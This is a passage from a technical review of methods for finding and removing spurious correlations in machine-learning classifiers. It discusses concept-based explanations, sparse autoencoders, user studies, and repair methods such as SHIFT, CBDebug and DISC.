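Concept directions are seldom perfectly perpendicular, so the sensitivity measured for another concept can include some of the tag's influence. If the tag usually sits near the wrist, the learned wrist direction might be 0.98r + 0.2t. The wrist sensitivity is then 1.96 for the sound network and 2.96 for the faulty one. Both are positive, so the TCAV score, which counts only signs, is the same for both networks. A reviewer who looked at the sizes would conclude that the faulty network relies more on the wrist and take that as a reason to trust it.

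The experiment with hand X-rays is consistent with this. The listed concepts were the regions a radiologist inspects (the finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist), and a radiologist annotated the images. Adebayo and colleagues compared the scores for these concepts in sound and faulty networks and found no statistically significant difference.

An algorithm can draw up the list of concepts instead. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts images into segments, groups similar segments, and treats each group as a concept for TCAV. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur, because a cue spread across the whole background has no segment of its own. Sparse autoencoders also propose features without a list and don't depend on segments, but this experiment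 did not include them.

Concept bottleneck models have the same limit as TCAV, since their list of concepts is fixed before training. The user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) avoids this problem for one of its two models, because the researchers added potentially spurious concepts to the list. According to the instructions included in the paper, which explain shortcut learning with the example of a wolf classifier that relies on snow, participants were to mark the concepts that seemed irrelevant. A study like this can show whether people recognise a bad concept when they read its name, which is easier than finding one that nobody has named.

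### Reading the weights of a simple model

People may do better when they can see the whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using linear models with at most eight inputs, all with ordinary names. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its output.

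In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high.

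People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001). But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model, although following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than people who did not (p = 0.003). The other unusual apartment was real and had a known price. People who saw the weights also made worse estimates for this apartment, and people who had no model estimated its price best.

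In this experiment, the presentation that most helped people predict the model made them worse at catching its mistakes. That matters for the study by Wong and colleagues, in which workers could often predict a sparse model's choices from its features, because predicting a model and catching its mistakes are different skills.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and typical American prices, and found the same pattern. In their third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments to some people, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The researchers suspect that the weights gave people so much to look at that they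 overlooked the odd combination of rooms. People who saw all eight weights did worst on several measures.

These participants were members of the public, and the model they saw had a weight that is reasonable for most apartments but wrong for a few. An expert looking for an objectionable association has a different task. Still, the third experiment suggests an easy precaution, having reviewers write down which features should affect the classifier's output before they see which ones do.

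A misleading explanation can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied five of a classifier's predictions and then tried to predict its answers on seven new images. One scenario used a well-known biased classifier of wolves and huskies. Some participants received explanations with no information about the classifier, to control for the possibility that any explanation makes people pay more attention. They predicted the classifier's answers less accurately than people who had no explanation. A feature with a wrong name may have the same effect on a reviewer.

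### Using a concept bottleneck to make decisions

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the largest test of concept bottleneck models with people, Bogani, Debole and colleagues asked 705 people to classify ten items each. In one study, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and in the other, 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each model had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds.

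The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions: no help, the model's label alone, the label with the detected concepts, or the label with concepts that the person could switch on and off to see whether the label changed. They chose the items so that the model labeled eight correctly and two incorrectly.

| Support | Emails: correct answers | Sparrows: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
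| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people were more accurate with the concepts than with no help. The difference between seeing the concepts and seeing only the label was 2 to 4 points and never statistically significant. The model was right on about 80% of the items, and people who used the concepts were only 2 or 3 points more accurate than the model.

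The items the model got wrong come closest to testing whether people catch faults. On the emails, people who saw only the wrong label answered correctly 55% of the time, and people who also saw the concepts did so 68% of the time. The gain is useful, but the evidence for it is thin (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons). People with editable concepts showed no significant gain on the same items. On the sparrows, the conditions did not differ significantly when the model was wrong, and the concepts helped mainly when it was right.

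People were more likely to edit concepts that the model had detected wrongly than those it had detected correctly. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. The gap was smaller for the emails, at 22% and 9%, perhaps because people can disagree about whether an email conveys time pressure. Participants therefore left most wrong concepts unchanged, and more than a third of those who could edit concepts never changed any.

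On the sparrows, people were right on 88% of the items for which they had changed a concept and 79% of the others. Editing made no difference on the emails. When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone. They acknowledge that people who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, since leaving out people who never edited did not raise accuracy on the emails.

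Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are easy to see, and when people use the controls. For the sparrows, the researchers had to pick photographs that showed all six concepts, because the collection's concept labels describe the species, not the individual bird.

All six concepts in each study were legitimate evidence, so participants had no wrong associations to find. They could notice an error in one prediction, such as a missed striped chest. To catch a wrong association, a person must judge that a correctly detected concept should not influence the label as it does. The editable version would allow this, since switching a concept off and seeing whether the label changes is a counterfactual test, but participants had no reason to use it that way.

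### Whether simpler tools find the same faults

Even if features from inside a network help, they take effort to extract and name, and a reviewer might find the same faults more easily another way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined this for language models. They collected 113 tasks made up of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained small classifiers on a language model's representation of the text, either directly or after a sparse autoencoder had split the representation into features.

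The autoencoder's features did not make better classifiers. The researchers simulated two practitioners, one with the autoencoder available and one without, who each picked whichever method scored best on validation data for each task. The practitioner with the autoencoder chose it for 14 of the 113 tasks and had slightly lower average accuracy on new data. Results were similar when training examples were few, when one answer was rare, or when some labels were wrong.

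Two of the tasks had faults directly relevant to the search for wrong associations, and the researchers noticed both by looking at autoencoder features.

The first task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. One feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could score well on this dataset by reading only the last character. They also ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier, trained without the autoencoder, on 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. It too responded most strongly to punctuation, so this method would also have revealed the problem.

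The second was an established collection of sentences that annotators had marked as grammatical or not. One autoencoder feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels were ungrammatical. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result differed from the label for 25% of them. Logistic regression again picked out the same kind of mislabelled sentence, but the single autoencoder feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences alone. This is probably because logistic regression had learned some of the annotators' mistakes, while the autoencoder had never seen the labels.

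Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that simple baselines could provide much of the same insight. But they found both faults with the autoencoder first, and applied the baseline when they already knew what to look for. This shows that logistic regression can confirm a known fault, but not that someone who had only logistic regression would have discovered it. As the researchers note, the baseline also gives one ranking of texts for the whole classifier, while the autoencoder can separate several cues of different importance. If a classifier relied on real evidence for 90% of its accuracy and a full stop for the rest, the top-ranked texts might show only the real evidence.

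The researchers also tried a language model as the reviewer. For three tasks on which autoencoder-based classifiers did badly with altered texts, one language model described the eight most relevant features and another ranked them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task needed all eight features. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the altered texts. One feature had the description "mentions of living rooms", which sounds ideal for detecting the phrase "living room". Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it responded only to the English words, and the description gave a reviewer no reason to suspect this.

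The result can depend on how strong the baseline is. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoder method use features from the whole text instead of only the last token. The share of tasks on which it beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they let the baseline use the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7%.

### The case for features that nobody thought to list

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these results but argue that they come from the wrong kind of task. In their view, autoencoders do poorly when someone wants to detect a known concept or make a model express it, because simpler methods can target the concept directly. Reconstructing a representation from sparse features can only lose information about a known concept. Autoencoders are useful for finding out which concepts matter when no one can name them in advance.

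Their main evidence is a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025 for finding out what predicts an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. It has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts.
2. Select the features that predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe what each selected feature responds to, and treat each description as a hypothesis.

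The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as prompting a language model, grouping texts by topic, counting word sequences, and skipping the autoencoder. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. In related work on the human preference data that developers use to train chatbots, the same group found that raters often preferred toxic responses, an association developers would want to know about.

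Peng and colleagues explain why such a method can tolerate unreliable features. Once a feature has suggested a concept, someone can label the texts for that concept and test whether it predicts the outcome, without using the feature again. A feature that misses half the texts about protests can still suggest "protests" as a hypothesis, though it would not work as a detector. This fits the procedure in earlier sections, where a feature suggests a possible problem and a counterfactual test determines whether it is real.

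The division between known and unknown concepts doesn't fully explain the evidence, though. Peng and colleagues classify Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments as tests of known concepts, and most of them were. But the full stops were an unknown concept, and logistic regression could also find them, at least in hindsight. The headline method also searched for concepts that predict facts about the world, so using it to check a classifier would mean replacing the outcome with the classifier's predictions. Peng and colleagues propose using autoencoders to discover spurious features based on the argument and related results.

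Some simple tools don't look inside the classifier at all. *UNMASK* (2026) starts from candidate cues on the surface of a text, each with the label it seems to favour. For a cue b and its label y, it compares the classifier's rate of predicting y on two groups of real training texts: those that contain b but whose correct label is not y, and those without b. In an invented example, a filter for toxic comments marks 60 of 200 harmless comments that mention a religion as toxic (30%), and 50 of 1,000 comparable comments that do not (5%). The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives

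z = (0.30 − 0.05) / √(0.092 × 0.908 × (1/200 + 1/1,000)) = 11.2

which chance would almost never produce. Cues that pass go on to counterfactual tests. This screening is cheap, since it needs only the classifier's predictions and the existing labels, but it cannot test a cue that never appears with the opposite label, such as the drains in a collection where only pneumothorax patients have them.

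An even simpler tool is to remove the part of the input that a sound classifier would need. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers discovered shortcuts this way in datasets where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences, which should be impossible without a shortcut. Lee and colleagues note that researchers often discover such shortcuts by chance or intuition, and hope that methods for examining a model's internals will make the search more systematic.

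### What a decisive trial would need

No single study described here tested people on a cue they didn't already know about, used real experts and compared readable features with a strong alternative. A trial that did all three could ask radiologists to review chest X-ray classifiers. The researchers would train some classifiers to rely on a cue and leave others sound, then confirm which were which by adding the cue to images.

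The cue would have to be missing from every list that the reviewers or the method started with. The instructions should give reviewers a general warning about shortcuts, because real reviewers know that classifiers can take them, even if they don't know which one. Giving no warning would make the task harder than it is in practice, and naming the kind of cue would make it too easy. The cues should also vary, because heat maps are well suited to finding a tag in the corner, but every method that Adebayo and colleagues tried failed on a blur.

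Experts matter because only someone who knows how hospitals work can see that a drain is the wrong kind of evidence. The dog and apartment studies relied on people who may not have had relevant knowledge, and the email and sparrow tasks were chosen for the general public. Bogani and colleagues describe a study by Furby and colleagues (2025) that recruited people with expertise in dermatology. It had no group that worked without help or saw only the label, so it could not measure what the concepts contributed.

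The comparison group should receive the best simple tools and equal time to use them. These tools are accuracy for separate groups of patients, the classifier's most confident mistakes, heat maps, image swaps and a screening test like the one in *UNMASK*. The other group would receive readable features. A tool like the one by Kerrigan and colleagues would suit this group because it can rank features by their link to a given error. In their news classifier, one feature was associated with science and technology articles that the classifier had labeled as business. The tool's rankings also include features that are spurious or hard to interpret, so the trial would show whether experts can tell these from the useful ones in the time they have.

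Reviewers would have to name the suspected cue, because a low rating alone could reflect general distrust. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's inner workings counts as evidence only if a test could prove it wrong. In their example, every doctor in a translation model's training data is male, so a component that is active for doctors could represent either the profession or gender. Researchers can tell which only by testing it on sentences about female doctors. A reviewer's answer should therefore include a prediction that the researchers can check on new images, such as "the classifier will miss a collapsed lung if there is no drain".

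Reporting faults in sound classifiers would count against a method. Suppose that reviewers using features report a fault in 60% of faulty classifiers and 50% of sound ones, while reviewers using simple tools report a fault in 40% of faulty classifiers and 5% of sound ones. If one classifier in ten is faulty, only 12% of the first group's reports are correct, compared with 47% of the second group's. In a study that included only faulty classifiers, the features would look better because the reviewers using them caught more faults.

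The trial would also need more people than most earlier ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 30% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 42 reviewers in each group. Furby and colleagues had 13 people per condition in their general-public test, and an earlier study of concept explanations by Das and colleagues (2023) had 15. With 15 in each group, a trial could reliably detect a rise from 30% only if it reached about 80%. Recruiting 84 radiologists is expensive, which may be one reason most of the existing evidence comes from people recruited online.

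## Correcting the classifier

Once a team has confirmed that a classifier relies on a wrong association, the team can correct a single prediction, delete the feature, or delete the feature and retrain the classifier. Each option takes more work than the one before. All three require named features, because whoever makes the change has to know which number represents the drain or the background.

### Correcting one prediction

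Someone who notices a wrong concept score in a concept bottleneck model can enter the right value, and the model recomputes the label:

ŷ = f(ĉ₁, …, cᵢ, …, ĉₖ)

Here ĉ₁ to ĉₖ are the model's scores and cᵢ is the value the person entered. Researchers call this a test-time intervention because it happens while the model is in use and doesn't change the weights.

The invented pneumothorax classifier has a constant of −1.5 and weights of 1.5 for a visible lung edge, 2.5 for a chest drain and 0.5 for a portable scan. Suppose a healthy patient has a portable scan and the classifier mistakes a heart monitor lead for a drain. The score is −1.5 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the classifier reports a collapsed lung. When a doctor changes the drain value from 1 to 0, the score falls to −1.0 and the classifier correctly reports no collapsed lung.

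The doctor has fixed a detection error, but the real fault is the drain's weight of 2.5, which hasn't changed. A patient whose lung has recovered but who still has the drain gets −1.5 + 2.5 = 1.0 even without a portable scan, so the classifier wrongly reports a collapsed lung, and the doctor has no wrong value to correct. A patient with an obvious collapsed lung, no drain and no portable scan gets −1.5 + 1.5 = 0, a probability of 0.5, even when every concept score is perfect. The doctor could force the right answer by entering a false value, but only for patients whose diagnosis the doctor already knows.

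When there are detection errors, whether corrections still help depends on where the concepts came from. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiment, the models could also flag uncertain concepts for correction. The table gives accuracy with corrections from a perfect annotator and from a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time.

| Source of the concepts | No corrections | One concept, perfect annotator | All uncertain concepts, perfect annotator | All uncertain concepts, 80% expert |
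|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven in the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Twelve that annotators would list | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| The same twelve, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| Twelve written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% | 55.4% |

With the right concepts, a single correction gave almost all of the gain. But with automatically labelled concepts, replacing the scores with the true values made the model much worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each model's own scores to 0 or 1. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount, although the model's yes-or-no answer for each concept stayed the same. The label predictors had relied on information leaked through the exact scores, which any correction removes.

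The benefit of correction also depends on which concepts the corrector gets wrong. A language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the language model's corrections produced 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the expert's produced 42%. Most of the language model's errors were about whether the robot had knees, the concept that needed correcting most often.

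### Partial corrections that do harm

A doctor shown fifty concepts will check only a few, and correcting only some of the errors can make a correct diagnosis wrong. Suppose a patient has a collapsed lung, no drain and a portable scan. The classifier wrongly scores the lung edge at 0.2 and the drain at 0.6, so the total is −1.5 + 0.3 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.8. It correctly predicts a collapsed lung because the two errors cancel. If the doctor corrects only the drain, the total falls to −0.7 and the classifier predicts a healthy lung. Correcting the lung edge too raises the total to 0.5, which makes the diagnosis right again.

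Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measured how often this happens. For a set S of corrected concepts, they define the harm as

harm(S) = average label error after correcting S − average label error before any correction

where the error is the training loss, not the share of wrong answers. Their models pass unnamed values to the label predictor alongside the concept scores, like the leaky models that Espinosa Zarlenga defends. They trained these on the bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. Since 50 concepts have 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections, they followed 512 random orders in which a person might correct them one at a time.

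Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training term, which penalises label errors when every concept is correct, did what it was meant to do at the end of the process. Correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average loss by 0.0019, whereas without the term it raised the loss by 0.0198. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through at least one point where the model was worse than before anyone had touched it. Verghese and colleagues then added a term that penalises each harmful step:

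the average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

With both terms, 51.4% of the orders passed through a harmful point, and the average harm at the worst point fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections was almost the same with both terms (78.1%) as with the first alone (78.2%).

The 91.2% counts any rise in the loss, however small, and 0.0054 is a tiny rise. Doctors also don't correct concepts in random order. The more useful result is that the harm was larger for lists that left out more of what determines the species, and in artificial data it rose with the weight of the unlisted concepts. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the label predictor learns to rely on particular combinations of concept scores and unnamed values, and that a correction changes the scores but not the unnamed values. They also prove that corrections can do large harm even when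 Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage hold almost exactly. A team that plans to let experts correct concepts can test for this harm with little effort by replaying the corrections its experts would be likely to make on labelled examples.

### Deleting the feature

Changing every later prediction requires changing the classifier. If its decision layer uses named concepts, deleting a concept means setting its weight to zero. If a sparse autoencoder has split the network into features, deleting a feature means setting its activation to zero each time the network runs.

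Switching off one feature is seldom enough to correct a classifier. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers switched off eight selected features of an aircraft classifier one at a time, first at the spot in the image where each was strongest and then everywhere. One feature had a larger effect than the others, but no prediction changed. The evidence was spread over several features and positions, much as it was in the invented classifier with fifty small drain features.

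Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a method called SHIFT that deletes a whole group. They tested it on short biographies, where a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M had to tell professors from nurses. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and no statistic could show which of the two the classifier was supposed to learn. SHIFT has four steps:

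1. Split the language model's internal values into features, with sparse autoencoders at many places in the network.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's output m would change if each feature were zero. For a feature with value a, a quick estimate is −a · ∂m/∂a. With a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, that is −0.6. A slower version averages the gradient at ten points between the feature's value and zero. Keep the features with the largest effects.
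3. Have a person look at what each of these features responds to and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Switch off the irrelevant ones and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

For the biographies, 67 features passed the second step, and the judge found 55 of them irrelevant. Marks and colleagues then tested the classifier on balanced data. The table gives the share of biographies for which it predicted the right profession, the share of predictions that matched the person's gender (50% is ideal), and its accuracy on whichever of the four groups (male nurses, for example) it classified worst.

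| Classifier | Profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons with the largest effect on gender switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Features with the largest effect on gender switched off | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
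| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In every column, SHIFT with retraining came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data, though it used no balanced data. Selecting features by their measured effect on gender is a demanding comparison because it did use balanced data. That method matched SHIFT on average but was 13 points behind on the worst group, so the person's judgement of what the features meant added something that the measured effects lacked.

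Retraining on the biased data did not bring the fault back, probably because deleting 55 features throughout the network had left the classifier little information about gender to learn from. The autoencoders' reconstruction errors, which made up 1% to 15% of the variation in the network's values, stayed in place and could have carried some of that information. Marks and colleagues introduced the fault themselves, and biographies contain obvious signs of gender. A harder test would use a cue that a reader wouldn't recognise in a list of activating words.

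### A benchmark for deletion

Researchers who develop sparse autoencoders have turned SHIFT into a benchmark, spurious correlation removal. As Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe it, a classifier learns a target such as profession from data in which a second attribute such as gender goes with it. The benchmark then switches off the features that represent the second attribute and measures accuracy on balanced data. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

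score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

For SHIFT without retraining, the figures above give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

Automated versions of SHIFT save labor but remove the human judgment that made the method interesting. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used the 50 features with the strongest link to the unwanted attribute and had a language model discard those it could not interpret. The model discarded few, and scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tried between 1 and 200 features on the biographies and kept the number that worked best on development data. Because both procedures start with knowledge of the unwanted attribute, they test whether an autoencoder has isolated gender but not whether a person would have noticed that the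 classifier relied on it.

Recent scores are far below 0.86. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) tests autoencoders on two language models, with and without a training change that replaces 30% of the words or word pieces with dots. The dots break up words that usually occur together, which should make the autoencoder less likely to merge them into one feature. The scores are percentages, given for four limits on the number of active features.

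| Language model | Training | 20 active | 40 active | 80 active | 160 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Ordinary | 19.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 8.4 |
| Pythia-160M | With dots | 20.3 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 22.8 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | With dots | 21.2 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 32.8 |

Even the best of these autoencoders achieved only a third of the possible improvement. The dots helped in five of the eight settings, by up to 11.8 points, and made little difference in the others. Brzozowski and Chung also report mixed gains from their change to the training. It helped at every setting on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it helped only when more than about 110 features were active.

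These scores may differ from SHIFT's partly because SHIFT deleted features at many places in the network, while these autoencoders cover a single layer, which the attribute can bypass. SHIFT also had a person choose the features, while here they were selected by ranking. The scores show that switching off the features most associated with a cue often leaves most of its influence behind, but they don't mean that deletion fixes only a third of a typical fault.

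### Why ordinary retraining brings the cue back

In an image classifier with few concepts, deletion alone can lower worst-group accuracy. For *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra had six computer science students mark the concepts they considered spurious in models trained on the Waterbirds photographs. In one model, a post-hoc concept bottleneck on CLIP, deleting the marked concepts reduced worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%.

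This model used only about 10 to 30 concepts and relied heavily on the backgrounds. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that it had made little use of the birds' own features because the backgrounds were an easier cue, so deleting the background concepts left it with little useful information. Deletion can also skew predictions toward one class. If someone deletes "beach" and "lake" but keeps the large weights for landbirds, the model classifies nearly every bird as a landbird.

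Retraining the decision layer without the deleted concepts raised worst-group accuracy to 33.2%. Accuracy was still very low because the retrained layer relied on other background concepts. Before the repair, the five most important concepts for waterbirds included "beach" and "lake", and those for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". Afterward, the top five included "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

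The photographs were unchanged, with about 95% of the waterbirds in front of water, so any remaining concept that detected water still reduced the training error. The concept list contained more than 200 general concepts, and the penalty on weights had kept "water" out of the first model because "beach" and "lake" already supplied the same information. The students saw only the concepts the model relied on, so they could not reject unused ones such as "water". "Bamboo" makes sense as a concept because many of the land backgrounds in this dataset are photographs of bamboo forest.

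### Turning the objection into new training weights

CBDebug, a three-step method proposed by Enouen and Galhotra, uses the rejected concepts to change the training data. The model can already score every training image for "beach" or "forest", so those scores can replace hand-written labels for the cue.

The model scores each training image on every rejected concept, so image i has a list of scores vᵢ as well as its true label yᵢ.

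**Reweight.** The aim is to give each image a weight such that, in the weighted data, the scores no longer predict the label. The method, permutation weighting, first makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the labels at random among the images. In the copy, a beach is as likely to go with a landbird as with any other bird. A small classifier then learns to tell pairs (y, v) in the shuffled copy from pairs in the original data. If it gives a pair the probability p of coming from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is

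u = p / (1 − p)

An image with p = 0.5 keeps a weight of 1. A cue-label pair gets a large weight if it is rare in the real data but would be common if the cue and label were unrelated.

The ideal weights follow from the Waterbirds counts. Of the 4,795 training images, 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. If the labels were shuffled, the expected number of waterbirds on land would be 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825, but the actual number is 56. So p = 825 / (825 + 56) = 0.936, and u = 0.936 / 0.064, or about 14.7. The table compares the ideal weights with the average weights CBDebug assigned based on one student's choices.

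| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | Average weight in CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights shift the data in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should. In the original data, 5% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The weights change these shares to about 39% and 88%, while ideal weights would make both 74%. Some of the correlation between bird type and background therefore remains, presumably because the concept scores detect the background imperfectly.

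**Augment.** A weight of 7 on a handful of images makes training unstable, so CBDebug also alters images that have low weights. It converts each weight to a probability,

probability = [(largest u − u) / (largest u − smallest u)]²

and with that probability mixes in a picture of a rejected concept, keeping the label. If every image had its group's average weight, the method would alter every waterbird on water, 85% of landbirds on land, 42% of landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land. For the post-hoc bottleneck, the result is 75% the original photograph and 25% a generated picture of, say, bamboo. For a prototype network, the method pastes in patches that activate the rejected prototypes.

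CBDebug has a weakness in that it chooses the picture at random from all the rejected concepts. An image of a waterbird on water may be given a picture of bamboo, which weakens the correlation, or of a beach, which doesn't.

### What CBDebug achieved

The other model in the student sessions was PIP-Net, a prototype network that had learned 100 to 200 image patches as concepts. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with the standard deviation across runs.

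| Repair | Post-hoc bottleneck: average | Post-hoc bottleneck: worst group | Prototype network: average | Prototype network: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 ± 1.3% | 25.8 ± 3.0% | 92.3 ± 0.3% | 71.9 ± 2.7% |
| Deletion | 61.2 ± 18.8% | 13.9 ± 15.8% | 92.6 ± 0.4% | 74.4 ± 2.2% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 66.9 ± 2.8% | 33.2 ± 6.4% | 92.4 ± 0.1% | 72.5 ± 1.0% |
| Reweighting only | 80.0 ± 8.0% | 55.6 ± 15.2% | 93.2 ± 0.4% | 74.2 ± 4.8% |
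| Altered images only | 64.5 ± 4.8% | 25.9 ± 11.4% | 92.4 ± 0.6% | 75.5 ± 2.9% |
| CBDebug | 73.6 ± 6.3% | 51.9 ± 16.2% | 93.7 ± 0.7% | 79.4 ± 4.3% |

CBDebug doubled the worst-group accuracy of the post-hoc bottleneck, but only to about half, so the classifier was not repaired. All of that gain came from reweighting, since adding the altered images did not improve on reweighting alone, and using only the altered images gave no gain. On the prototype network, reweighting and altered images helped more together than either did alone, and CBDebug did better than two methods that need no named features, which reached 71.7% and 75.4%.

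The spread matters as much as the averages, because with a standard deviation of 16 points, one session could easily end at 36% and another at 68%. Enouen and Galhotra list this variance as a limitation. The six sessions also started from only three trained models, with two students working on each, so they are not six independent tests.

Part of it may come from the students, who agreed with each other less about concept names than about image patches. Two students working on the same Waterbirds model agreed 97.9% of the time on average when they judged patches in the prototype networks, but 51.4% when they judged concepts by name in the post-hoc bottlenecks. On dog and cat photographs from the MetaShift dataset, where the cue is an indoor or outdoor setting, agreement was 82.4% for patches and 44.8% for names.

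The gains were much smaller on MetaShift, where worst-group accuracy rose from 84.5% to 89.3% for the post-hoc bottleneck and from 52.4% to 57.3% for the prototype network.

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, to judge whether each concept name was spurious. It rejected more concepts than the students did. Deletion alone lowered the post-hoc bottleneck's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 2.5%, and CBDebug raised it to 58.3%.

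### Letting the algorithm choose what to remove

Discover and Cure, or DISC, the method of Wu and colleagues, removes the person from the loop. It assumes that real evidence for a class appears throughout the class, while a spurious cue comes and goes. During training, it repeats the following steps:

1. Group the training images of each class into clusters, using an ordinary network's representation and predictions, and combine one cluster from each class into an "environment". The clustering happens once, but the combinations change as training proceeds.
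2. For each environment, compute how its images alone would change the weights of the decision layer, and measure how far that change points along each concept's direction.
3. Take the variance of this measurement across the environments as the concept's sensitivity.
4. Mix generated pictures of the most sensitive concepts into training images of the other classes.

Suppose the measurements for the class "cat" in four environments are 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.0 for "bed", and 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 for "pointed ears". The variance is much higher for "bed" (0.16) than for "pointed ears" (0.0025), so DISC treats the bed as spurious and adds beds to pictures of dogs. Unlike CBDebug, DISC never adds a cue to the class that already has too much of it. When Wu and colleagues chose the pictures at random instead, the results were worse.

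DISC raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.7% on Waterbirds and from 62.1% to 73.5% on MetaShift. These figures aren't directly comparable with CBDebug's, because DISC started from an ordinary network and could retrain every layer, while CBDebug retrained only the last layer of the post-hoc bottleneck. On Waterbirds, DISC also used the true group labels to give the rare groups more weight, which by itself brought an ordinary network to 76.2%. GroupDRO, which relies entirely on those labels, reached 90.6%.

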